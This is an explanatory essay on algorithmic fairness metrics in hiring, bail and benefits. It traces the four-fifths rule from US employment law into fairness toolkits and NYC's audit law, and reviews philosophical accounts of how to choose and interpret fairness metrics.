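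The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the current procedure in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

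Suppose a delivery company hires only people who can lift 50 kilograms, and 60% of men and 30% of women pass the test. If workers lift 50-kilogram parcels every day, the company has a good defense. If the heaviest parcel weighs 20 kilograms, it probably doesn't. And if a gentler test would identify good workers equally well while passing more women, the company could lose for refusing to use it. An auditor would calculate the same ratio of women's to men's pass rates, one half, in all three cases.

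Proving the disparity also takes judgment. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery couldn't rely only on figures showing that they were concentrated in certain jobs. They had to identify the hiring practice responsible. Watkins and Chen give the example of women who want to become firefighters in Brooklyn. A court might compare the number hired with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and the choice could decide the case. In a San Francisco lawsuit they cite, two experts used different standard statistical tests and disagreed about whether the disparity was significant.

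### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule, to decide more quickly which disparities deserved attention. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer would have needed to hire at least 40 women to satisfy the rule.

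The same paragraph of the guidelines lists exceptions, which matter in cases like these.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Employer before recruiting more women | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| Same employer afterward | 50 of 100 | 50 of 200 | 50% |

The small employer fails, but hiring one more woman would have brought its ratio up to 80%, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The large employer passes, but chance can't plausibly explain its gap, and the guidelines allow agencies to count smaller differences that are both statistically and practically significant. The last employer hired ten more women by advertising to women with less experience, but its ratio fell from 80% to 50%. The guidelines let agencies excuse such a gap when special recruiting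 has made the applicant pool unusual.

The four-fifths rule was never binding law, because Title VII lets the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. According to Watkins and Chen, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

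### A rule of thumb becomes a definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a mathematical definition. In their version, a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if

selection rate of the minority group / selection rate of the majority group ≤ 0.8

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" acknowledges that its numerical definition of disparate impact simplifies the law. It mentions the business necessity defense, states that the formula ignores statistical significance, and notes that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". Selbst and colleagues later used the definition as an example of the formalism trap.

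The definition made a new kind of guarantee possible. Suppose a company hires 40% of women and 50% of men, exactly at the limit. Someone who guessed that everyone hired was a man and everyone rejected was a woman would be wrong about 40% of the women and 50% of the men, an average error of 45%. A wider gap would make the guesses more accurate. So if nobody can guess applicants' sex from the rest of their data with an average error of 45% or less, no hiring program that uses only those data and hires 40% of women can break the rule. In general, if the company selects a share β of the minority group, the critical error is

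1/2 − β/8

An auditor can therefore certify the data without seeing the company's software. Feldman and colleagues also proposed altering data that failed so that it no longer revealed people's group membership. But certification considers only the disparity, not the employer's defense. A fire department's records of applicants' strength would help someone guess their sex, so the data could fail certification even if the job required strength.

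The formula also uses a different comparison group from the rule it was based on. Federal agencies compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare it with the majority. Suppose an employer hires 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from a second group and 36% from a third. The third group's ratio fails under the guidelines, at 36/60 or 60%, but passes under the formula, at 36/40 or 90%.

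Watkins and Chen point out that the result also depends on which outcome counts as positive. In hiring this is easy to decide, because people want to be selected. But suppose a court's software recommends detention for 10% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants. If release is the positive outcome, the ratio is 90/95, or about 95%, and the software passes. If detention is the positive outcome, the ratio is 200%, and the software still passes because the formula only flags ratios of 80% or less. Some toolkits also flag ratios above 125%, but they would detect this disparity only if it were measured in detentions rather than releases.

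### The rule in fairness software

Watkins and Chen examined seven fairness products in February 2022 and found that six suggested the 80% threshold, a convention for deciding which employers to investigate. Salesforce and a mortgage-monitoring company applied it to finance, which has its own discrimination law. IBM's AIF360 used it in a tutorial about medical spending. Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, also applied the 80%–125% range to other metrics, so that a model could "pass" if its false positive rates were close enough.

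Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It suggested no threshold and warned users about portability traps. Even so, one data scientist who couldn't find a threshold there took the 80% figure from AIF360 instead.

Watkins and Chen put total downloads at more than 600,000, but Fairlearn accounted for over half of these, and downloads don't show how many people relied on the threshold or whether anyone was harmed. The toolkits' documentation does show that programmers moved a legal rule into fields where it had no legal standing, and dropped its exceptions and the employer's defense. This is probably the clearest single case of both the formalism trap and the portability trap. The confusion persists in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States.

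### When correcting the ratio is unlawful

American law separately forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a trait such as race. An employer's response to a bad ratio can itself be disparate treatment.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam. White firefighters had done better than others, and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The disparity in scores was not enough to justify a decision based on race.

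Developers can meet a fairness metric by setting a separate cutoff for each group. This method works mathematically on any classifier, but it may be illegal for a hiring test because the 1991 Civil Rights Act forbids employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

### European equality law

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed how European courts apply this test and found that judges decide case by case whom to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disadvantage must be. The European Court of Justice has set no general threshold, and judges have often relied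 on intuition instead of statistics, so programmers have no single rule to encode.

Wachter and her coauthors value this flexibility but see a weakness in its reliance on intuition, which is a poor guide when discrimination is hard to notice. Someone turned away at a shop door knows it, but a person who never sees a job advertisement may not realize that software hid it from them. Courts will therefore need statistics more often. Wachter and her coauthors propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

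Suppose a company hires for two kinds of job.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Women's share of hires | Women's share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Administration | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 44 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 37% | 57% |

Overall, women look badly disadvantaged, and the company would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 59%. Within each job, men and women do equally well. But if recruiters had steered women toward administration, comparing people within each job would hide that discrimination. Somebody has to decide whether job type is a legitimate basis for comparison, and Wachter and her coauthors leave that to the courts. Their measure gives judges consistent evidence but doesn't decide the case, so it solves only part of the problem they describe.

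### New York City's hiring audits

New York City took a more numerical approach. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

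The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 50% and still comply, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

Many tools give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss serious bias. Suppose ten men and ten women apply. Five men score 95, five women score 60, and everyone else scores 40. The median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 100%. But if the employer interviews the five highest scorers, all of them will be men.

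The rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An audit of the software alone would fall into the framing trap. Some auditors go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks, because its authors think a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient.

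*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Some employers may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

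The city had also received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, staff routed only 3 correctly. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. The city also struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

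### Tools that pass without working

Even a perfectly enforced bias audit could miss that a hiring tool doesn't predict job performance. Narayanan observes that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether their tools predict it. In one test he cites, a video interview tool scored the same recording much higher when someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

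Software that rejected applicants at random would do very well in a New York audit, because with enough applicants every group's selection rate would be nearly the same. Narayanan thinks such tools still harm people, because applicants have to perform for a machine that can't assess them, and because employers use the tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs in places like shops and call centers.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that civil rights law already addresses validity, because the question under the 1964 Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. That is true once a worker has shown a disparity. But an employer doesn't have to defend a practice that affects every group equally, so the random software would escape a disparate impact claim, just as it escapes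 detection by the ratio. The legal test otherwise captures more than the ratio does.

### The law in December 2026

The federal government has been retreating from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Education Department dropped its own version in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

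In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they pressure employers to make decisions based on race, as New Haven did. It also reinterpreted the employer's defense to require only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. On that reading, the delivery company with 20-kilogram parcels might be able to keep its 50-kilogram test by arguing that strong workers are useful.

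The DOJ opinion didn't change Title VII, and workers can still sue under federal or state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). But they can expect less help from the EEOC. In October the commission withdrew its guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). On December 8 it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

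TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted to rescind the rule on the same day, though NPR's account of that day's meeting doesn't mention the vote. The National Law Review had earlier reported that the change was due to take effect in January 2027 and wouldn't alter how other agencies use the guidelines.

State laws on AI discrimination differ. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate. Under that law, a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent.

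The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies hiring software as high-risk. Developers of such software must examine their data for possible bias and design the software so that people can oversee it, but the Act sets no ratio for them to meet. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

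These changes support the claim that fairness is politically contested. Within about eighteen months, American officials went from enforcing a doctrine to calling their own guidelines for it unconstitutional. A toolkit that labels a ratio below 80% "disparate impact" will keep doing so after the law changes unless someone rewrites it.

### The case for a fixed number

A crude number is much cheaper for officials to apply than a contextual test. Watkins and Chen say that a full disparate impact analysis is complex and expensive, and that regulators with limited resources use the four-fifths rule outside court. An agency responsible for thousands of employers can calculate a ratio for each of them but can't take them all to trial. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, told NPR that the workforce reports had helped the agency quickly identify which employers to focus on. NPR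 adds that the figures were usually not enough to prove discrimination.

Fixed numbers also give employers a target, which can be harmful. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) says employers have discarded tests that failed the four-fifths rule to avoid investigations, whether or not the tests were objective. The employer that hired 50 men and 35 women could reach 80% by hiring five more women or seven fewer men.

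New York's experience weakens the argument that numbers are easy to enforce. Local Law 144 has an exact formula, but the formula didn't make it easier for officials to find out which employers used the software, obtain their audits and check them. Officials could also do little about a bad result, because the law sets no threshold and doesn't require employers to justify their results. Under the 1978 guidelines, the number served a better purpose, as a reason to ask an employer for an explanation, but this worked only as long as an agency was willing to ask.

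## Replies that keep the metrics but limit what they show

Fleisher proposes treating every group fairness metric the way the 1978 guidelines treated the four-fifths rule, as a reason to ask questions. On this "evidence account", meeting a metric is some evidence that a system is fair and failing it is some evidence that it is unfair, but further facts can always defeat that evidence. Other researchers treat the metrics as imperfect measurements, choose among them by asking what good is at stake, or rebuild them from theories of justice.

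### Metrics as evidence

Fleisher argues that unequal false positive rates can be evidence of unfairness even though fair systems sometimes have them. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though murderers can wear gloves and someone may have stolen the weapon from an innocent owner. On this view, counterexamples such as Hedden's coins refute only the claim that equal rates define fairness. This directly answers the formalism trap, because an auditor can treat a gap as evidence without believing that fairness consists of equal rates.

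In Fleisher's procedure, the auditor uses the moral principles that matter in a setting and the known facts about it to work out what results a fair system would produce there, then compares these with the actual results. How strongly a gap indicates unfairness depends on how often fair and unfair systems would produce one. Suppose an auditor thinks a bail tool is as likely to be fair as unfair, and expects a large gap in false positive rates from 80% of unfair tools and 20% of fair ones. Finding such a gap raises the probability that the tool is unfair from 50% to 80%.

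New information can break the link between a gap in a fairness metric and unfairness. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Fleisher's example is a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they could repay a loan. It should be equally informative for Black and white users, so we would expect a fair score to be calibrated by group. Because of the conflict theorems, we should then expect a fair score to have unequal false positive rates if the groups' repayment rates differ. An auditor who knows this might expect 90% of fair scores and 95% of unfair ones to have such a gap. Finding a gap then raises the probability of unfairness only from 50% to 51%.

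In rebutting defeat, the original evidence still counts, but stronger evidence outweighs it. Lisa's coat on the rack suggests that she is in the office, but a trustworthy colleague's word that she is out today is stronger evidence. Fleisher argues similarly that COMPAS's calibration is some evidence that it is fair, but that its unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence that it isn't, because in pretrial detention it matters more who risks being jailed needlessly than whether a score is equally informative across groups.

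The two cases are harder to tell apart than Fleisher suggests. Base rates also differed in Broward County, and COMPAS was roughly calibrated, so the same theorems would predict its gap in error rates. Fleisher replies that the difference in rearrest rates results from injustice, such as biased policing and unequal economic opportunities. That makes the gap evidence about American criminal justice as a whole. Someone who asks only whether COMPAS adds to the injustice could still say that the base rates undercut the gap as evidence that it does.

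Fleisher also takes the gap to indicate that a larger share of harmless Black defendants are held in jail. COMPAS's error rates can't show that without information about how judges respond to the scores. The evidence account allows auditors to consider such information, but an auditor who adopts it can still leave that information out and fall into the framing trap.

### Managing the news

Fleisher is more skeptical of using metrics as constraints. Equalizing COMPAS's false positive rates by leveling down is an example of what Fleisher calls "news management", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis. The developer arranges to receive good news about the system without changing what made it unfair.

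Some constraints do remove the cause of unfairness. If a score is miscalibrated because its training data misrepresented one group, and the main harm comes from the new mistakes this causes, recalibrating the score can help. But forcing a model to pass a fairness test also makes the test less informative. If developers adjust every model until it passes, fair and unfair models will pass equally often, so an auditor will learn nothing from the result.

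### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that each metric is a necessary condition for fairness in some settings. Michele Loi, Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari, for example, start from the principle that people with equally strong claims to a benefit should have equal chances of getting it, whatever their group. A claim might rest on need, effort or something else, and the setting determines which metric expresses the principle. They choose equal error rates for a school that gives money to pupils likely to drop out.

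In Fleisher's counterexample, the school favors Black pupils to redress past wrongs. A contextualist could reply that this new aim creates a new context. Fleisher answers that the benefit, the groups and the features that justify help are the same as before, and that dividing contexts more finely would look ad hoc. But if past wrongs give Black pupils a stronger claim to the money, the features that justify help have changed, so Loi and his coauthors could keep their principle and reject the metric. They would then have to settle most of the moral questions about a program before choosing its metric.

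On the evidence account, an auditor who didn't know the school's aim would be right to investigate the unequal error rates, and could stop after learning the aim. This is an advantage, since auditors usually begin with incomplete knowledge.

Fleisher also considers the view that equal rates contribute something to fairness without being necessary for it. The objection is that deliberate discrimination and an innocent cause can produce the same rates. For Fleisher, a biased system is wrong because of something like discrimination or a lack of equal respect, and the rates only indicate whether it is present.

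### Does evidence of fairness require a theory of fairness?

The auditor in the bail example assumed that 80% of unfair tools and 20% of fair ones would have a gap. Nobody can get such figures by counting, because there is no collection of tools already sorted into fair and unfair, and sorting them would require some idea of fairness. Sahlgren (2023), in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, similarly argues that purely formal metrics can't guide developers' choices without a substantive conception of fairness. Users of a metric must still decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to allow and which goal takes priority when two conflict.

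Fleisher accepts that the auditor needs moral principles, and says the account is compatible with several theories. One holds that a practice is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that permits it, and another equates fairness with equal opportunity. An auditor may not have to choose between them to begin an investigation. People with different theories can agree that a court should explain why it jails harmless members of one group more often, much as doctors treated fever as a sign of illness before they knew what caused infections. Rebutting defeat requires more, because to conclude that COMPAS's error rates outweigh its calibration, the auditor has to say which matters more in a bail hearing, the question that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

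### Fairness as something to measure

Social scientists often study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs, and estimate them from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that fairness is also a construct, and that researchers often confuse it with the formulas they use to measure it.

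They recommend checking whether a measure is reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed, and valid to the extent that its results are meaningful and useful. They divide validity into seven aspects. One of their examples is software that rates American teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores.

| Check | Question | Teacher ratings |
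|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Are results stable when the thing measured hasn't changed? | An experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Such a large swing doesn't |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept, and only that? | Test scores capture only part of good teaching |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents got a low score |
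| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | Ratings might reflect pupils' poverty |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to calculate it? | Ratings might be checked against pupils' later success |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support well-founded ideas about the concept? | Ratings this erratic probably wouldn't |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools fired teachers with low ratings, and others taught to the test |

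Fairness metrics are weakest on content validity. Jacobs and Wallach cite four accounts of equal opportunity by the philosopher Richard Arneson and doubt that comparisons of rates could represent more than one or two of them. Many conceptions of fairness involve procedural justice, which comparing rates does not measure. A developer who reports equalized odds should therefore say which conception of fairness the metric is meant to measure.

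Jacobs and Wallach say that ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different ideas of fairness, so their results could disagree without either being wrong. Choosing between these ideas is a choice of values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that presenting it as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects most.

Reliability is easier to check. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless people in each group, and each audit includes 25 harmless people per group. More than a third of these audits would show a gap of at least 10 percentage points by chance. An auditor who repeated the calculation on new samples would see the result change.

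Convergent validity is harder to establish because it requires a measure researchers have already validated, and no such measure exists for fairness. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement among unvalidated measures can give a false sense of security. Two risk scores that both use arrests to measure crime may agree closely because they have the same error.

This approach addresses the formalism trap by separating fairness from its measurements. Checking consequential validity also helps with the framing and portability traps, because judging the consequences of using a metric requires studying the place that uses it. The correction that narrowed a college's gaps while missing most of its struggling students would fail this check. But validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach give no rule for when a metric is good enough to use.

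### Choosing a metric by the good at stake

Wielinga's *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* tries to answer the framing, portability and formalism traps together. The short paper, from the 2023 European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, applies the philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of complex equality. Walzer argued that a community values many social goods, such as money, health care and political power, and that each has its own principle of distribution. If a community thinks health care should go to those who need it, rich people should not get better care because they are rich. Walzer calls it tyranny when one good improperly determines who gets another. Some influence of one good on another is acceptable, as when employers consider applicants' education.

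Wielinga turns this theory into four questions and applies them to an algorithm that selects people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. The worry is that the algorithm flags people without a university education more often than graduates.

| Question | Answer for unemployment benefits |
|---|---|
| 1. What social goods does the system distribute? | Social security |
| 2. What principle should govern each good? | Need |
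| 3. What spheres of society do (a) the distributor and (b) the recipients represent? | (a) Political power; (b) education |
| 4. What principle does the algorithm actually follow? | Depends on how the installed system selects people |

The fourth question applies only to existing systems, and Wielinga doesn't work out an answer. The choice of metric depends mostly on the second. Wrongly withholding something a person needs is a serious harm, so the agency should flag as few honest claimants as possible, whatever their group. Wielinga concludes that the best available metric compares how often each group suffers this error.

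The paper mislabels that error. Its formulas treat "do not flag" as the positive prediction, so an honest claimant who is flagged counts as a false negative, but the text calls such cases false positives. The mislabeling matters to anyone who follows the advice literally, as the example of a hypothetical agency with 1,000 claimants in each group shows.

| | No university education | University education |
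|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 950 | 950 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 190 (20%) | 95 (10%) |
| Fraudulent claimants | 50 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claimants not flagged | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |

Under the formulas' coding, the false positive rate is the share of fraudulent claimants whom the algorithm misses. This rate is 20% in both groups, so the system would pass, although honest people without a degree are twice as likely to be inspected as those with one (20% against 10%). Wielinga intends to compare these two inspection rates. The slip is easy to correct and doesn't affect the argument from need.

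The questions help against the framing trap. The first requires an auditor to find out what happens to people after they are flagged. If payments continue during an inspection, a wrongly flagged person suffers suspicion and stress but keeps the money. Wielinga mentions that fraud detection may distribute such harms too, but the argument about withholding a needed good depends on the assumption that a flag can make people lose their benefits.

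The questions also offer some protection against the portability trap. Suppose another agency uses the same predictions to offer people help with their paperwork. The system now distributes assistance, so an honest claimant might want to be flagged. An auditor who answered the questions again would notice the change, but the theory doesn't require anyone to do so.

Wielinga's answer to the formalism trap is weaker. Wielinga argues that complex equality isn't a mere formalism, because several goods with different principles can make fairness hard to determine. But a problem can be hard and still be purely formal. Question 3(a) is a better answer, because it asks whether the distributor should distribute this good at all. Wielinga's example is a government algorithm that assigns people romantic partners, which many people would find objectionable even if its error rates were equal.

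Wielinga admits two main limitations. The first is that race, gender, disability and sexual orientation aren't social goods, so the theory doesn't put them at the center of an audit. An auditor could use the theory to condemn an agency that distributes benefits by race rather than need, but the theory wouldn't prompt the auditor to check for this. That is a serious gap in a guide to metrics that people mostly use to compare races and sexes. The second is that the list of social goods is open-ended and everyone has some amount of each, so it may be unclear which ones to consider.

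A third difficulty is that communities may not agree on what a good means. Unemployment benefits are an example, because many countries tie them to past employment or contributions as well as need. Someone who sees them as insurance would answer the second question differently. Wielinga accepts this doubt about agreement but leaves the choice of principles to other work.

### Rebuilding the metrics from theories of justice

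Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, keep the mathematics but make its moral assumptions explicit. They build a metric from four choices:

- how much each decision benefits or harms the person it concerns;
- which groups to compare;
- which people have an equal claim to the benefit;
- which pattern of distribution is just.

Demographic parity results from one set of choices. Suppose that being selected is worth a to everyone and not being selected is worth b, whatever their group and whether or not they have the predicted property. Then each group's average benefit is

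b + (a − b) × selection rate

If everyone has the same claim and justice requires equal average benefits, the selection rates must be equal whenever a and b differ. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 makes the average benefit equal to the selection rate.

Other metrics keep the requirement of equality but change who has a claim to it. Equal opportunity in lending considers only people who would repay, while predictive parity compares only people the program selects. A bank that adopts equal opportunity therefore assumes that a loan is worth the same to every applicant who would repay it, that what happens to people who default doesn't matter, and that equality is worth having even if it leaves everyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues say all these assumptions are open to dispute. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) later described the purpose of this work as revealing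 the normative choices hidden in technical definitions.

They illustrate the problem with an invented cancer drug. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses 0.8 years if the drug causes side effects and nothing if it doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile only for people with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials didn't represent them well.

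Suppose the majority and minority groups each have 100 patients. Sixty majority patients and 20 minority patients have a 70% chance of avoiding side effects, and the rest have a 30% chance. Treatment reduces expected loss from 0.4 years to 0.24 for patients with the 70% chance, but raises it from 0.4 to 0.56 for the others.

| Rule | Average loss, majority | Average loss, minority |
|---|---|---|
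| Treat everyone with a 70% chance | 0.304 years | 0.368 years |
| Treat 40% of each group | 0.336 years | 0.400 years |
| Treat 20% of each group | 0.368 years | 0.368 years |

The 40% and 20% rules satisfy demographic parity. Treating 40% of each group harms both, because it denies the drug to 20 majority patients who would probably benefit and gives it to 20 minority patients whom it would probably hurt. An auditor who assumed that treatment always helps would count this as progress.

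Baumann and colleagues suggest replacing equality with maximin, the principle of doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, which the philosopher John Rawls popularized. This rules out the 40% rule. But it permits the 20% rule, because no other rule reduces the minority's loss below 0.368 years. Maximin as they define it allows a hospital to withhold a helpful drug from 40 majority patients even though this benefits nobody. The hospital could avoid this by choosing the rule that is best for the other group when several are equally good for the worst-off group. Their framework also allows other patterns, such as giving extra weight to the worst-off group or guaranteeing every group a minimum.

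Knowing what caused a difference between groups may not be enough to choose the right pattern. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) use two counterexamples to reject the rule that a decision maker should enforce demographic parity exactly when the difference comes from injustice or faulty measurement. They also point out that "we're all equal", the assumption Friedler and colleagues described, could mean that groups have the same potential at birth or the same abilities now. Unequal schooling could make the first true and the second false. The cancer drug also counts against the rule, because unrepresentative trials may well be unjust, but equal treatment rates would still hurt the minority.

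The framework addresses part of the framing trap, because an auditor can include a decision's consequences in its value. It also helps with the portability trap. The county that texts flagged defendants and the one that jails them would assign very different values to a flag, so their metrics would differ even if they used the same software. However, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that these values are hard to determine in practice. Comparing averages can also hide unfairness to people within a group.

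The formalism trap remains, because the result is still a formula about outcomes. Baumann and colleagues admit that they can't represent some theories of justice, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's. Nozick judged a distribution by how people came to have what they have. On that view, two identical distributions can differ in fairness if one came about by theft and the other by gift.

### Flowcharts for choosing a metric

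Guides to choosing a metric are quicker to use. Users of the flowchart by Barr and colleagues answer questions such as whether the data are biased, whether base rates differ and which errors matter most. In their examples, Barr and colleagues recommend demographic parity for a program that screens CVs, and equal average accuracy on spam and other mail for a spam filter that handles political emails. For a tool that predicts reoffending, they recommend comparing the groups' AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend.

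The recommendation for reoffending has a serious weakness, because each group's AUC depends only on how the tool ranks people within that group. If a court added two points to every Black defendant's score, their ranking and AUC would not change, and the tool would still pass. Judges who compared the scores directly would treat Black defendants as more dangerous than white defendants with the same original score.

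The hiring example relies on a doubtful reading of the law. Barr and colleagues assume that most jurisdictions require "equity" in CV screening and cite the American hiring guidelines and New York City's audit rules, but neither requires equal selection rates.

They also warn that their flowchart "may be too prescriptive in certain cases" and may leave out relevant details. They link this danger to the portability trap, which the flowchart is meant to reduce. Because most of the literature behind the flowchart is Western, they ask people in other cultures to review its advice. The flowchart also does not address the framing trap, since it covers only fairness in predictions. Barr and colleagues say that a full assessment would examine how the data arose and what people do with the results.

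### When the rates are the same but the treatment isn't

The formalism trap includes overlooking aspects of fairness other than outcomes. Suppose two benefit offices use the same software and make the same decisions about identical claimants. One shows flagged claimants the evidence and listens to their side before deciding, while the other does neither. The hearings happen not to change any decisions, so every metric based on decisions is the same for both offices.

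Many people would still say the second office treats claimants unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should be. The second office listens to nobody, so its claimants have the latter complaint, which metrics that only compare groups can't detect.

Fleisher's account is compatible with this complaint, but both offices have equal rates, so the rates are no evidence for or against it. The auditor would have to read the offices' procedures or talk to claimants. Jacobs and Wallach can explain that content validity is missing, but they don't offer a measure of procedural justice. Wielinga's question about who should distribute a good goes beyond outcomes, but it concerns the office's authority, and both offices might have the authority to inspect claims.

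Baumann and colleagues could give a hearing a separate value and add it to each claimant's benefit. The second office would then score lower, and might fail a minimum standard even though it treated every group alike. This improves on comparing error rates, and the job seekers valued appeals equally at high and low error rates, which suggests that people value appeals separately from accuracy. But if a hearing is one benefit among others, an office could make up for denying it by paying claimants a little more. Someone who thinks people have a right to answer an accusation would not accept that trade.

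## Replies that study the whole institution instead of the model

The error rates of a benefit office's software don't show whether the office hears claimants before it stops their payments. Some critics therefore want to assess the whole office, with the software as one part of it, as Selbst and colleagues recommended in 2019. Later writers have gone further and asked why the groups' records differ and whether so much should depend on one decision.

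### Starting with whether to build

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers work through the five traps in reverse order. A county thinking of buying a pretrial risk score would take roughly these steps.

| Trap | What the county should find out |
|---|---|
| Solutionism | Whether it could reach its goal without a score |
| Ripple effect | How judges and defendants will respond, and whether predicting danger will crowd out other aims |
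| Formalism | Whose idea of fairness the tool follows, and whether a defendant can challenge the result |
| Portability | Whether the assumptions in borrowed code hold in this county |
| Framing | Which decision has to be fair, and who takes part in it |

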